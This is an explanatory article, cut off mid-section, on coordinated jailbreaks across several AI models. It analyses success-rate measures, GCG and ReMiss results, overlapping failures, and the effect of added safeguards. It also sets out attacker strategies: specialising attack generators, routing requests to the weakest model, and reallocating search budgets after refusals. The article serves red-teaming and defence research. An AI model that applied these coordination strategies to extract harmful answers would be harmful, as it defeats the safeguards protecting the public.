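# Coordinated jailbreaks against several AI models at once

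## What does it mean to attack several models at once?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce harmful output its developers trained it to withhold. Researchers usually test jailbreaks on one model at a time and report how often each attack works on that model. But an attacker can choose among many models and reuse what works on one against the next. In a coordinated attack, the attacker targets several models as a group and uses results from some to decide what to send the others. How much the attacker gains depends a good deal on whether they need an answer from any one model or want every model to fail.

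### Safety training and the ways around it

A large language model learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of web pages, some of which contain dangerous material. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it helps with ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. This safety training makes refusals likely, but it does not reliably delete what the model learned from the dangerous material.

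*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, repeats an explanation by Wei and colleagues of why safety training fails. One cause is competing objectives. The model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a well-chosen input can bring these objectives into conflict. The other cause is mismatched generalisation. The model learned its skills from a much wider range of text than its refusals, so a request in an unusual form can draw on those skills without triggering a refusal.

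Many jailbreaks are hand-written. Their authors wrap the request in a role-play, a story or a cipher, and Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 such prompts that people were circulating in the wild. Optimised attacks replace the human author with a search. The best-known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the request and keeps changing it so as to make an agreeable opening to the answer more probable. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) writes the objective as

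$$\max_{x'} \; p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x')$$

where $x'$ is the altered request, $y^{*}$ is the agreeable opening and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Maximising that probability is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, $\ell = -\log p_\theta(y^{*} \mid x')$, which researchers call the loss. The loss is only a stand-in for success, since a model can open agreeably and then say nothing useful.

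In its basic form, GCG runs a fresh search for every request. An attacker can instead train a separate model, called an attack generator, on many requests until it can turn any new one into an adversarial input for a given target without another search. Generators matter for coordination because an attacker with several targets can train several of them, and then has to decide what each should learn.

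How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the models. *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes white-box access (parameters, architecture and gradients), gray-box access (limited signals such as the probabilities of output tokens) and black-box access (inputs and outputs only). *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests the attacks AutoDAN (white-box), LAA (gray-box) and PAIR (black-box). PAIR needs no gradients because a second language model writes the prompts and revises them based on the target's replies.

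Companies keep the weights of most of their strongest models private, so outsiders can't run white-box attacks on them. An attacker can still develop an input on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the closed one, and hope that it transfers. In the original 2023 evaluation, GCG's suffixes transferred with success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, according to *From Models to Services*. Both models have long been superseded, so these figures are now only of historical interest.

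Transfer is also uneven. *SoK* (2026), a robustness study that shares its short title with the survey by Hong and colleagues, found that the attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Several attacks worked better on the new target than on the surrogate, the model they were developed on. *One Leak Away* (2025) finds that when developers fine-tune private models from a public one, exposure of the public model raises the private models' jailbreak risk.

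Defences have improved in the meantime. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring, but estimates that sophisticated attackers still succeed within ten attempts about half the time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about jailbreaks reliable enough to support a long harmful project, Davies reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though every system tested was still broken.

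### Counting success against a group

Somebody has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful help, and with thousands of answers that somebody is usually another model, the judge. In the notation of *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a judge $J$ gives each answer a score for how far it fulfils the harmful request, and the attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Write $s_m^n = 1$ when an attack on model $m$ succeeds for request $n$, and $s_m^n = 0$ when it fails. The success rate (ASR) against model $m$ over $N$ requests is then

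$$\mathrm{ASR}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_m^n .$$

A second measure, for an attacker who will take an answer from any of $M$ models, comes from Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*. Their any-model success rate (WASR) is

$$\mathrm{WASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigvee_{m=1}^{M} s_m^n .$$

The symbol $\bigvee$ is a logical OR. It returns 1 for a request if at least one model in the group gave way, and 0 if they all held. An invented example with three requests and three models shows how the two rates come apart:

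| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Any model | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |

No model here fails on more than two of the three requests, yet the attacker gets an answer to every request because the models don't all fail on the same ones. If model B had given way on requests 1 and 3, as model A did, each model's own rate would stay the same, but the any-model rate would drop to 2/3 because every model would refuse request 2. So individual success rates alone can't show how exposed a group is.

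The formula also assumes that every model faces the same requests, which isn't true of every multi-model test. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, and investigators obtained attack-planning information from each within 12 hours, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported. The result shows that all four could fail, but because the GAO gave each chatbot only one of two scenarios, it can't be used to calculate an any-model rate or to rank the four.

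The judge that scores the answers can distort the results. When Hong and colleagues reran a judge on identical outputs, the measured success rate changed with the description of the harmful behaviour they gave it. They also warn that a low rate can reflect a lack of skill rather than safety, for instance when a model cannot decode the cipher that disguises a request. Judging errors matter more for a group measure because they add up across models. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it would record at least one success on nearly 8% of requests that four models had all refused.

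### What the attacker wants, and how many inputs it takes

The last column of the table belongs to a different attacker from the one WASR describes. It helps to separate three goals.

An attacker who wants a single set of illegal instructions, and does not care which chatbot writes it, only needs to break one model. Once a model has answered, breaking a second on the same request adds little or nothing. Coordination here means sending each request to the model most likely to answer it, so the attacker does not need an attack that makes any one model answer every request.

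Another attacker might want to publish a jailbreak that works on any model its users choose. This attack succeeds only if it breaks every model, so coordination shifts effort towards the most resistant one. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* has this kind of goal, with one suffix meant to break a whole family of merged models, which developers make by combining the weights of existing ones.

A saboteur targeting a dozen companies' automated services might settle for disabling most of them, and would rather use few inputs, since each new one takes effort and may attract attention. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for this kind of attack as the fewest distinct inputs needed to break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. The attacker coordinates the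 inputs by looking for one that breaks many models, then aiming the next at the models that remain.

An attacker with any of the three goals can send several models the same unchanged input, called a shared input, or a separate input for each. The table doesn't show which happened in request 3, where the attack succeeded on three models, because the entries would look the same either way. The difference hardly matters to the attacker who wants any one answer, but it determines whether the saboteur needs one input or three.

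The choice also changes what an attacker has to coordinate. Someone who optimises a shared input has to combine the models' losses from the start, because every change to the text affects all the models, and a token that helps against one may hurt against another. An attacker who uses a separate input for each model avoids this conflict and can run one search per model, coordinating only by passing hints between the searches. Pasting the same hand-written prompt into four chatbots uses a shared input but involves no coordination, unless the replies from one chatbot change what the next one receives.

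Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make a related criticism of existing tests. Success rates for individual models fit an attacker who attacks each model separately, and transfer rates fit one who relies on a single input. They argue that real attackers work somewhere between the two.

### What can pass from one model to another

The richest information is numerical. With white-box access to several models, an attacker can compare their losses on the same request, though only roughly, because a given loss does not mean the same thing in every model. The attacker can also combine the models' gradients to see which change to the text would help against most of them. Xiang and colleagues' method uses this information, which someone typing into a commercial chatbot cannot get.

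The attacker does get text replies. A refusal may hint at which part of the request triggered it, and a partial answer shows that some of the wording was accepted. *Diagnose Before You Refine* describes a procedure for using these clues against a single model, in which a judge scores each reply on several criteria and the scores guide the next attempt. The next attempt in such a loop doesn't have to go to the same model.

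An even simpler option is a record of what worked, with one success or failure for each combination of request, input and model. This is enough for the saboteur's list, at least for deciding which models to attack next, though finding the next input may still require gradients.

An attacker can also carry over a general strategy, such as a style of persuasion or a way of disguising intent, without reusing any particular text. *SoK* found that two prompting attacks, PAP and ReNeLLM, transferred well, and suggests that they capture strategies that don't depend on any one model. This kind of sharing is the hardest to observe, because a person who breaks one chatbot and then starts on another uses what they learned from the first, even if the write-up presents the two as separate tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened in the GAO's case, because the agency withheld its techniques.

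### The wide-net-casting scenario

When a model answers a hard question poorly, people often try another model. In a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, Xiang and colleagues point out that a malicious user could do the same with a harmful request, and would succeed as soon as any model complied. They call this "wide-net-casting" and say that earlier research had largely overlooked it.

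Attacks on several models at once are not new. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trace attacks that draw on a cluster of models back to work from 2018. Xiang and colleagues' main additions are the success criterion (the OR in the formula above) and an attack designed to exploit it.

They begin by running $M$ independent copies of an existing method against a group of $M$ models, one copy per model, and recording whether any copy succeeds. A method that searches afresh on every request needs $M$ searches. A method with an attack generator needs $M$ generators, each trained on the full set of training requests against its own target. The pooled results already beat the best result on any single model.

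Xiang and colleagues' larger claim is that this "may still underestimate" the threat, because separate attacks don't use what is learned about one model against another, whereas a skilled adversary could use that information to target the whole group. To support this claim, a coordinated attack has to beat the separate ones on the same models and requests. Xiang and colleagues run that comparison, but their experiments differ from the scenario they describe, in which a user switches between chatbots. The language-model experiments target four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the coordinated method relies on losses that such a user could not normally see.

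A coordinated jailbreak makes models give the harmful answer themselves, which differs from splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies this kind of splitting, with a strong model doing the difficult but harmless work and a weaker, more compliant one adding the harmful part. The strong model's safeguards never fail, and the harm comes from the combination. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with a deliberate vulnerability in 43% of cases, compared with roughly 3% or less for either alone.

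Published cases of real misuse look closer to this division of labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models, and a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that asked ChatGPT about automation they could run through DeepSeek. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had flagged. The 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* adds that such actors may use different models at different points in an operation. These cases are good evidence that attackers move between models, but not that anyone has refined a jailbreak on one model for use against another, which a single company would have trouble spotting because it sees only its own part of the traffic.

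## How much does an attacker gain by trying several models separately?

Xiang and colleagues ran GCG, the suffix search, separately against four small language models. It jailbroke Gemma 2 on 24.0% of harmful requests, Vicuna 1.5 on 36.5%, Llama 3.1 on 28.8% and Mistral on 46.2%. Across the four, at least one model was jailbroken on 75.0% of the requests. An attacker who knew that Mistral was the weakest and attacked only that model would have got answers to fewer than half.

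The pooled rate is higher because the models often failed on different requests. Pooling also took four searches per request instead of one, and Xiang and colleagues don't report what success rate four searches per request against Mistral alone would have achieved.

### The models, requests and attacks

The requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, each with an example of the compliant reply an attacker would want. Like earlier papers, Xiang and colleagues used some of the requests to train attack generators and others for testing. All five GCG success rates match whole numbers of successes out of 104, a fifth of the set, so the test probably used about that many requests. If it used exactly 104, GCG got 48 answers from Mistral and 78 from the group.

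The judge, a language model called Beaver-Dam-7B, rated each answer, and any rating above 0.5 counted as a jailbreak. Xiang and colleagues ran every experiment five times and averaged the results. Averaging evens out luck in the search, but it can't correct for a judge that makes the same mistake each time or a small set of requests that happens to suit the attack.

A repeat of the test used ReMiss, which searches for effective suffixes and then trains an attack generator on them. ReMiss broke Gemma 2 on 45.2% of requests, Vicuna on 49.0%, Llama 3.1 on 38.5% and Mistral on 86.5%, and it broke at least one of the four on 92.3%. ReMiss is a much stronger attack than GCG, but trying all four models added only 5.8 percentage points to the best single-model rate, compared with 28.8 for GCG, because Mistral alone already answered most requests.

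Xiang and colleagues also attacked four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. A method called MLAI hides the attack in an image by adjusting it step by step, using the target model's gradients. Few attack generators existed for multimodal models, so they built one by fine-tuning the image generator PixArt-α on images that MLAI had produced. They tested both methods on MM-SafetyBench, a set of 5,040 text-image pairs covering 13 kinds of prohibited use. MLAI's single-model rates ran from 38.7% to 77.7%, and its any-model rate was 89.1%. The generator's single-model rates were slightly higher, and its any-model rate was 93.7%.

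Xiang and colleagues also scored toxicity, because a success rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. For each request, GPT-4o picked whichever of the group's answers was most likely to be useful for harm, and that answer's toxicity became the group's score. With GCG, the average score was 0.443 for Mistral alone and 0.736 for the group. The score rose almost exactly in proportion to the success rate, so the increase mostly reflects a larger number of harmful answers and is weak evidence that each answer was more harmful.

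All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and the largest have only 13 billion parameters, so their individual success rates are a poor guide to the commercial systems people use now. The relationship between individual and group rates is of more lasting interest, although the overlap between models' failures may also have changed.

### What the individual rates predict

Write $p_m$ for the success rate against model $m$. Even without seeing which requests succeeded, one can say that the any-model rate must lie between two limits:

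$$\max_m p_m \;\le\; \mathrm{WASR} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big).$$

The share of requests that break at least one model can't be lower than the highest single-model rate, because every request that breaks the weakest model counts. It equals that rate when every request that breaks another model also breaks the weakest one. It can't be higher than the sum of the single-model rates, which it reaches when no request breaks more than one model. For the four language models under GCG, the highest single rate is 46.2% and the sum is 135.5%, so the combined rate must be between 46.2% and 100%.

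Xiang and colleagues find that the any-model rate exceeds the single-model rates in every experiment. By definition, the any-model rate cannot be lower than the highest single-model rate, so the useful result is the size of the gain.

To judge whether a gain is large or small, it helps to know what to expect if the models failed independently, meaning that a success against one model gave no clue about success against another. The chance that all the models hold is then the product of their individual chances of holding, and the any-model rate is

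$$1 - \prod_{m=1}^{M} (1 - p_m).$$

If the models failed independently, GCG would get an answer from at least one of them on 81.5% of requests (1 − 0.760 × 0.635 × 0.712 × 0.538), or about 85 of the 104. The observed rate was 75.0%, or 78 requests. The models' failures overlapped somewhat more than independence predicts, but the gap is small enough that chance may account for part of it.

The table repeats the calculation for six sets of AdvBench results. The single-model and observed rates come from Xiang and colleagues' paper. The last column is calculated from those rates and isn't in the paper.

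| Group | Attack | Single-model rates (%) | Any model, observed (%) | Any model, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four language-model families | GCG | 24.0, 36.5, 28.8, 46.2 | 75.0 | 81.5 |
| Four language-model families | ReMiss | 45.2, 49.0, 38.5, 86.5 | 92.3 | 97.7 |
| Llama family | GCG | 2.0, 18.2, 28.8, 24.0 | 39.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama family | ReMiss | 4.8, 25.0, 38.5, 39.8 | 50.2 | 73.6 |
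| Four multimodal families | MLAI + PixArt-α | 74.0, 59.6, 69.2, 38.5 | 93.3 | 98.0 |
| LLaVA family | MLAI + PixArt-α | 59.6, 15.3, 36.5, 78.9 | 89.4 | 95.4 |

### Models that fail together

The Llama group consists of four Meta models: Llama 2 (7B), Llama 3 (8B), Llama 3.1 (8B) and Llama 3.2 (3B). Under GCG, the group's any-model rate was 17.3 points below the independence figure, compared with 6.5 points for the mixed group. At least one Llama model answered roughly 41 requests, where independence predicts 59, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Pooling the Llama models added 10.5 points to the best single rate, compared with the 27.8 points it would have added if they had failed independently.

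Xiang and colleagues expected something like this, since models from one family often share an architecture or training data and so may share weaknesses. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. A shortfall means only that the same requests tend to break several models, which can happen without any common flaw if some requests are easier than others.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all requests are easy and break any given model 80% of the time, while the other half are hard and break it 20% of the time. Each model's overall rate is 50%, so the independence formula predicts that at least one of four models will break on 93.8% of requests. But at least one would break on 99.8% of the easy requests and only 59.0% of the hard ones, which averages to 79.4%. The shortfall is over 14 points, even though the only weakness the models share is to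 the same easy requests.

Both language-model groups were tested on requests from AdvBench, so the mix of easy and hard requests can't alone explain why the Llama group's shortfall is so much larger. The mix could still contribute, because GCG succeeded less often against the Llama models than against the mixed group, and those few successes may have been mostly on the easiest requests.

The family effect is also much weaker among the LLaVA models. Their any-model rate in the table is 6.0 points below the independence figure, close to the 4.7 points for multimodal models from four different families. The reason may be that LLaVA models differ considerably in their safety training. Each adds an image-reading component to an existing language model, and the model names show that some use Vicuna and another uses Llama 2.

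Xiang and colleagues narrowed the group to two models of the same version, LLaVA-1.6 with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters. On MM-SafetyBench, MLAI broke the larger model on 16.7% of requests, the smaller on 34.3%, and at least one of them on 38.9%. It therefore broke both on 12.1% of requests (16.7 + 34.3 − 38.9), which is about 72% of the requests that broke the larger model. An attacker who had already tried the smaller model would gain 4.6 percentage points by also trying the larger one.

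Models from different developers can also fail on the same attacks. Xiang and colleagues developed attack generators on open-weight models and sent the resulting images to four closed models. With separately trained generators, the success rates were 43.6% against Qwen-VL-Max, 52.1% against GLM-4V-Plus, 38.9% against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 47.7% against GPT-4o. The rate of success against at least one model was 69.5%, compared with the 91.4% expected if the models had failed independently. That shortfall of almost 22 percentage points is larger than the one for the Llama family under GCG, even though four different companies built these models.

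Commercial developers may train their models to refuse in similar ways. But the inputs were transferred attacks, and the models may have been willing to answer some of the requests even without the altered image. Xiang and colleagues don't report a success rate for the same requests without the attack, which would help distinguish these explanations.

### What each extra model adds

Most of the experiments used a group of four models. For the multimodal models on AdvBench, with PixArt-α as the generator, Xiang and colleagues also reported the any-model rate, the share of requests on which at least one model was jailbroken, for every possible pair and trio. The average rate was 60% for one model, 78% for two, 88% for three and 93% for all four. Each added model raised the rate by less than the one before, because fewer requests remained that had not already succeeded.

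Individual pairs of models vary a good deal around these averages. The next table includes two values calculated from the published rates, the independence figure and the share of requests that broke both models.

| Pair | Either model, observed (%) | Either model, if independent (%) | Both models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP | 83.6 | 87.6 | 45.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP | 83.0 | 92.0 | 60.2 |
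| MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5 | 89.5 | 51.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL | 81.2 | 84.0 | 31.3 |
| InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL | 73.6 | 81.1 | 34.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL | 64.8 | 75.2 | 33.3 |

An attacker gains most from adding a model that fails on attacks the others resist. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have the highest individual attack success rates, at 74.0% and 69.2%, so an attacker going by those rates alone would pair them. Pairing InstructBLIP with LLaVA-1.5 works just as well, even though LLaVA-1.5's rate is only 59.6%, because its failures overlap less with InstructBLIP's.

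Adding Qwen2-VL, the most resistant of the four models, raised the combined success rate of the other three from 90.2% to only 93.3%, even though its individual rate was 38.5%. Most of the requests that broke Qwen2-VL also broke at least one of the others.

The attack broke all four models on 30.7% of requests, calculated as the sum of the four single rates, minus the six pair rates, plus the four trio rates, minus the rate for the full group. If the models failed independently, this figure would be 11.8%. All four models held on 6.7% of requests, compared with an expected 2.0% under independence. The models therefore break or hold together more often than they would by chance.

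An attacker who needs an answer from only one of the models succeeds 93.3% of the time. The success rate for making every model fail is 30.7%, and reaching it requires preparing a separate image for each model.

### Adding safeguards to every model

The success rates given so far are for models with only the safety training their developers gave them. Xiang and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with added defences. For the language models, they used SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes by the majority result, and RobustKV, which drops less important parts of the prompt from the model's working memory. For the multimodal models, they used VLGuard, which adds a round of safety training; IMMUNE, which steers the answer towards safety as the model writes it; and ASTRA, which shifts the model's internal activity away from patterns associated with jailbreaks.

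| Models and attack | Safeguard | Highest single rate (%) | Any-model rate (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, ReMiss | None added | 86.5 | 92.3 | 1.1 |
| | SmoothLLM | 38.5 | 61.5 | 1.6 |
| | RobustKV | 34.4 | 56.1 | 1.6 |
| Multimodal models, MLAI + PixArt-α | None added | 77.9 | 93.7 | 1.2 |
| | VLGuard | 22.9 | 40.2 | 1.8 |
| | IMMUNE | 20.9 | 37.2 | 1.8 |
| | ASTRA | 15.9 | 32.9 | 2.1 |

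Every safeguard greatly reduced the attacker's success rate, both against individual models and against the group, but in these experiments the proportional reduction was smaller for the group. With ASTRA, the highest success rate any single developer would have seen was 15.9%, while an attacker with access to all four models succeeded on 32.9% of requests.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. When single-model rates are high, the any-model rate is already near 100% and has little room to grow. When they are low, successes overlap less, and the independence formula gives close to the sum of the single-model rates. If four models each failed independently on 1% of requests, at least one would fail on about 3.9%. But the ratio doesn't always rise. For GCG, it was 1.6 without added safeguards, 1.7 with SmoothLLM and 1.5 with RobustKV.

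Within each protected group, all four models had the same safeguard. Competing companies are likely to use different ones, so a request that gets past one company's filter might be blocked by another's. If so, the safeguards' failures would overlap less than they did here, and an attacker would gain more from trying several services.

### Do real misusers switch between models?

In a clear case of wide-net-casting, one model would answer a harmful request that another had refused. Companies that investigate misuse of their own models have published several cases that partly fit this description.

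OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one case. In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned that their teams had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

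A Chinese model may not have written the plan that ChatGPT refused to write. The user's request had already laid out six lines of attack, which the status report broadly followed, and the user described a wider operation with hundreds of staff, who could have finished the planning themselves. OpenAI's investigators did find an account posting the campaign's hashtag with cartoons that were marked as AI-generated and did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. If the campaign ran that account, it probably used another company's image generator, but drawing cartoons is a different task from the planning that ChatGPT refused.

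The Russian and Chinese-language cases in OpenAI's October 2025 report are no clearer. The Russian operators seem to have needed a second model because they wanted videos, and nothing in the report suggests they were looking for one that refused less. The Chinese-language group wanted to automate mass phishing, but OpenAI could not establish whether the group did so, or with which model.

The strongest evidence that an actor moved between companies comes from a case that both OpenAI and Anthropic caught. OpenAI disrupted the actor's "A2Z" operation in 2024, and Anthropic exposed an influence operation linked to the same actor in 2025. The actor may have turned to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may already have been using both. Even if the actor did switch after losing access, they were responding to a ban, whereas the attacker in Xiang and colleagues' scenario responds to a refusal.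 OpenAI credits Anthropic's detailed public report with allowing it to connect the two operations.

Investigators can sometimes tell that attackers used an AI model without knowing which one. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), analysts examined code that criminals wrote to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. The code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score, which gave the analysts high confidence that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. They did not believe the model was Gemini, but they could not tell from the code whether Gemini or any other model had already refused to help the criminals.

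There is better evidence that people who misuse models can get access to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes actors who reach paid services anonymously through intermediary software, register accounts automatically and rotate through them, sometimes using free trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole a company's AI access keys and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Both practices make account bans less effective and would make it cheaper to try several services. Neither report shows that anyone tried several services to find a more compliant model.

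The jailbreaks in these cases also look quite different from the ones Xiang and colleagues tested. Google's analysts describe hackers telling Gemini to act as a security expert. This kind of role-play requires no gradients, and anyone can paste the same prompt into another chatbot, so switching is easy. But because the methods differ, the any-model rates for GCG or ReMiss can't be used to estimate how often real misusers would succeed by switching.

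Larger collections of cases also come from one company at a time. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 actions, all of them on Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If they do, the data underrepresents the attackers most likely to switch models.

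The published case studies also can't show how often people switch models. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", because it selected the most notable and novel ones. Estimating the rate would require following people after a refusal, including the many who never do anything serious enough for a company to investigate. If a user leaves after a refusal, the company can't tell whether that person gave up, did the work by hand or got the answer from a competitor.

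## Why can separate attacks understate the threat?

Attacking models separately is the best an attacker can do if they can send each model its own input and search for that input as long as they like, and if nothing they learn from one model helps against another. Xiang and colleagues suspect that separate attacks leave part of the danger unmeasured, which can happen only when at least one of these conditions fails.

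### When coordination adds nothing

Take one harmful request, and let $x_m$ be the input the attacker sends to model $m$. A model may answer the same input differently each time, so write $p_m(x_m)$ for the chance that this input breaks it. The models answer separately, so the chance that at least one of them breaks has the same form as the earlier formula for independent failures, applied here to a single request:

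$$1 - \prod_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - p_m(x_m)\bigr).$$

Each input appears in only one factor. A better input for model A shrinks A's factor and leaves the others alone, so the chance of breaking at least one model goes up or, at worst, stays the same. Whatever the attacker sends elsewhere, the best input for A is the one most likely to break A. The same goes for every other model, which gives

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_M}\Bigl[1 - \prod_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - p_m(x_m)\bigr)\Bigr] = 1 - \prod_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl(1 - \max_{x_m} p_m(x_m)\Bigr).$$

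Separate attacks achieve the right-hand side if each finds the best input for its own model. If those inputs break model A 50% of the time and model B 30% of the time, at least one model breaks 65% of the time, and no joint plan can do better. The any-model rate is the average of this chance over all requests, so separate attacks maximise it too.

This works even if the same requests are hard for all the models. The any-model rate will be lower, but the best inputs won't change. The attacker's goal doesn't matter much either. Someone who needs every model to fail wants to maximise the product of the $p_m(x_m)$, which also splits into one problem per model.

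Coordinating attacks on several models can help only if the attacker's choices for one model affect their options or chances of success on another. The attacker may have limited queries or computing time to divide among the models, or may rely on an attack generator that lacks the capacity to handle every kind of request. They may also learn something from one model that helps them attack another, or have to use the same input on several models.

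### A generator that can't learn everything

Suppose an attacker has two target models and 100 requests, 60 about fraud and 40 about malware. Each model has its own generator, which can master only one kind of request. The generator then jailbreaks its model on every request of that kind and on none of the others.

When the two generators are trained separately, both end up targeting fraud, because it yields 60 successes and malware yields only 40. Both models then answer the same 60 fraud requests and none of the malware requests. If the attacker assigns one generator to fraud and the other to malware, all 100 requests succeed on one of the models.

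| Training | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Average of the two (%) | Any model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Divided by kind | 60 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Model B's developer would see the success rate fall from 60% to 40% and might conclude that the attack had got weaker.

The gain from coordination disappears if one generator can master both kinds of request. It also disappears if fraud requests work only on model A and malware requests only on model B, because separately trained generators would then specialise anyway. This complicates Xiang and colleagues' argument that generators should specialise because each model has its own weaknesses. Coordination adds most when separately trained generators would converge on the same requests.

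Xiang and colleagues found some evidence that separate training has a limit. They gave their separately trained image generators extra training, to match the total time spent on the coordinated version. The any-model rate on AdvBench rose only from 93.3% to 93.4%, and with the VLGuard safeguard it stayed at 37.5%. Generators trained jointly, with each one steered towards the requests it handled best, reached 100% without the safeguard and 50.8% with it. Training time therefore doesn't explain the difference. The separately trained generators may have been too small to do better, or their training may have settled on a poor solution that a generator of the same size could improve on. Training larger generators separately would help distinguish these explanations, but Xiang and colleagues don't report doing so.

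Their results on closed models, the only ones for which they give single-model rates after joint training, fit the capacity example less well. All four rates rose, by 7 to 9 percentage points, whereas in the example one has to fall. There is still some sign of a division of labour. The any-model rate rose from 69.5% to 86.8%, and among requests that broke at least one model, the average number of models broken (the sum of the single-model rates divided by the any-model rate) fell from 2.6 to 2.5. So the extra successes were largely on requests that had previously failed against every model. But the attacks were transferred from open models, and the paper doesn't report the rates against those models, where a fall would be easiest to see.

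### Searches that run out

A limited budget gives the attacker a simpler reason to coordinate. Suppose they can run 200 searches across two models to get 100 requests answered, and each search has a 50% chance of working. Separate attacks use one search per request on each model. Model A answers 50 requests and model B answers 25 of the remaining 50, for 75 in total. But half the searches on model B went to requests that model A had already answered.

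An attacker who drops each request once it succeeds gets the same 75 answers from 150 searches. The other 50 searches are enough to try the remaining 25 requests on both models again. If these searches also work half the time, the total rises to about 94. But requests that have already failed on both models are probably harder than average, and if the new searches work only one time in five, the total is 84.

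The first formula shows why this pays. Its derivative with respect to one model's chance of breaking is

$$\prod_{k \neq m} (1 - p_k),$$

which is the chance that all the other models hold. Improving the attack on a stubborn model is worth a lot when the others are likely to refuse, and nothing once one of them has answered.

An attacker could save even more effort by predicting which model an attack will succeed against. Xiang and colleagues trained a router to do this. They first attacked all four multimodal models with a set of training requests and picked out the best answers by hand. The router then chose one model to attack for each new request. Its success rate was 99.1%, compared with 100% for attacking all four. When the models had VLGuard, the rates were 48.7% and 50.8%. The time per request fell from 9.12 seconds to 4.34, not counting the attacks needed to train the router.

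This kind of routing depends on models having different weak spots, and recent evidence suggests they do. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Attempts about exploit development succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 but never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attempts succeeded 45.6% of the time, and Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation. A tree search, in which one model writes prompts and develops the most promising ones, succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Franco doesn't report what share of requests succeeded against at least one model, but it must lie between 8.8%, the highest of the three rates, and 22.3%,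 their sum.

Franco also found that just over half of the successes against each Fable model came in the first step of the tree search. An attacker with a fixed budget may therefore do better to switch models after a few failures than to keep trying the same one, though he didn't test this.

### Clues from other models, and inputs that several models share

Clues from one model help an attacker with another only because the attacker can't try every possible input. If they could, they would find the best input for each model without clues. A real search stops when the budget runs out, so a good hint about where to start can make an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

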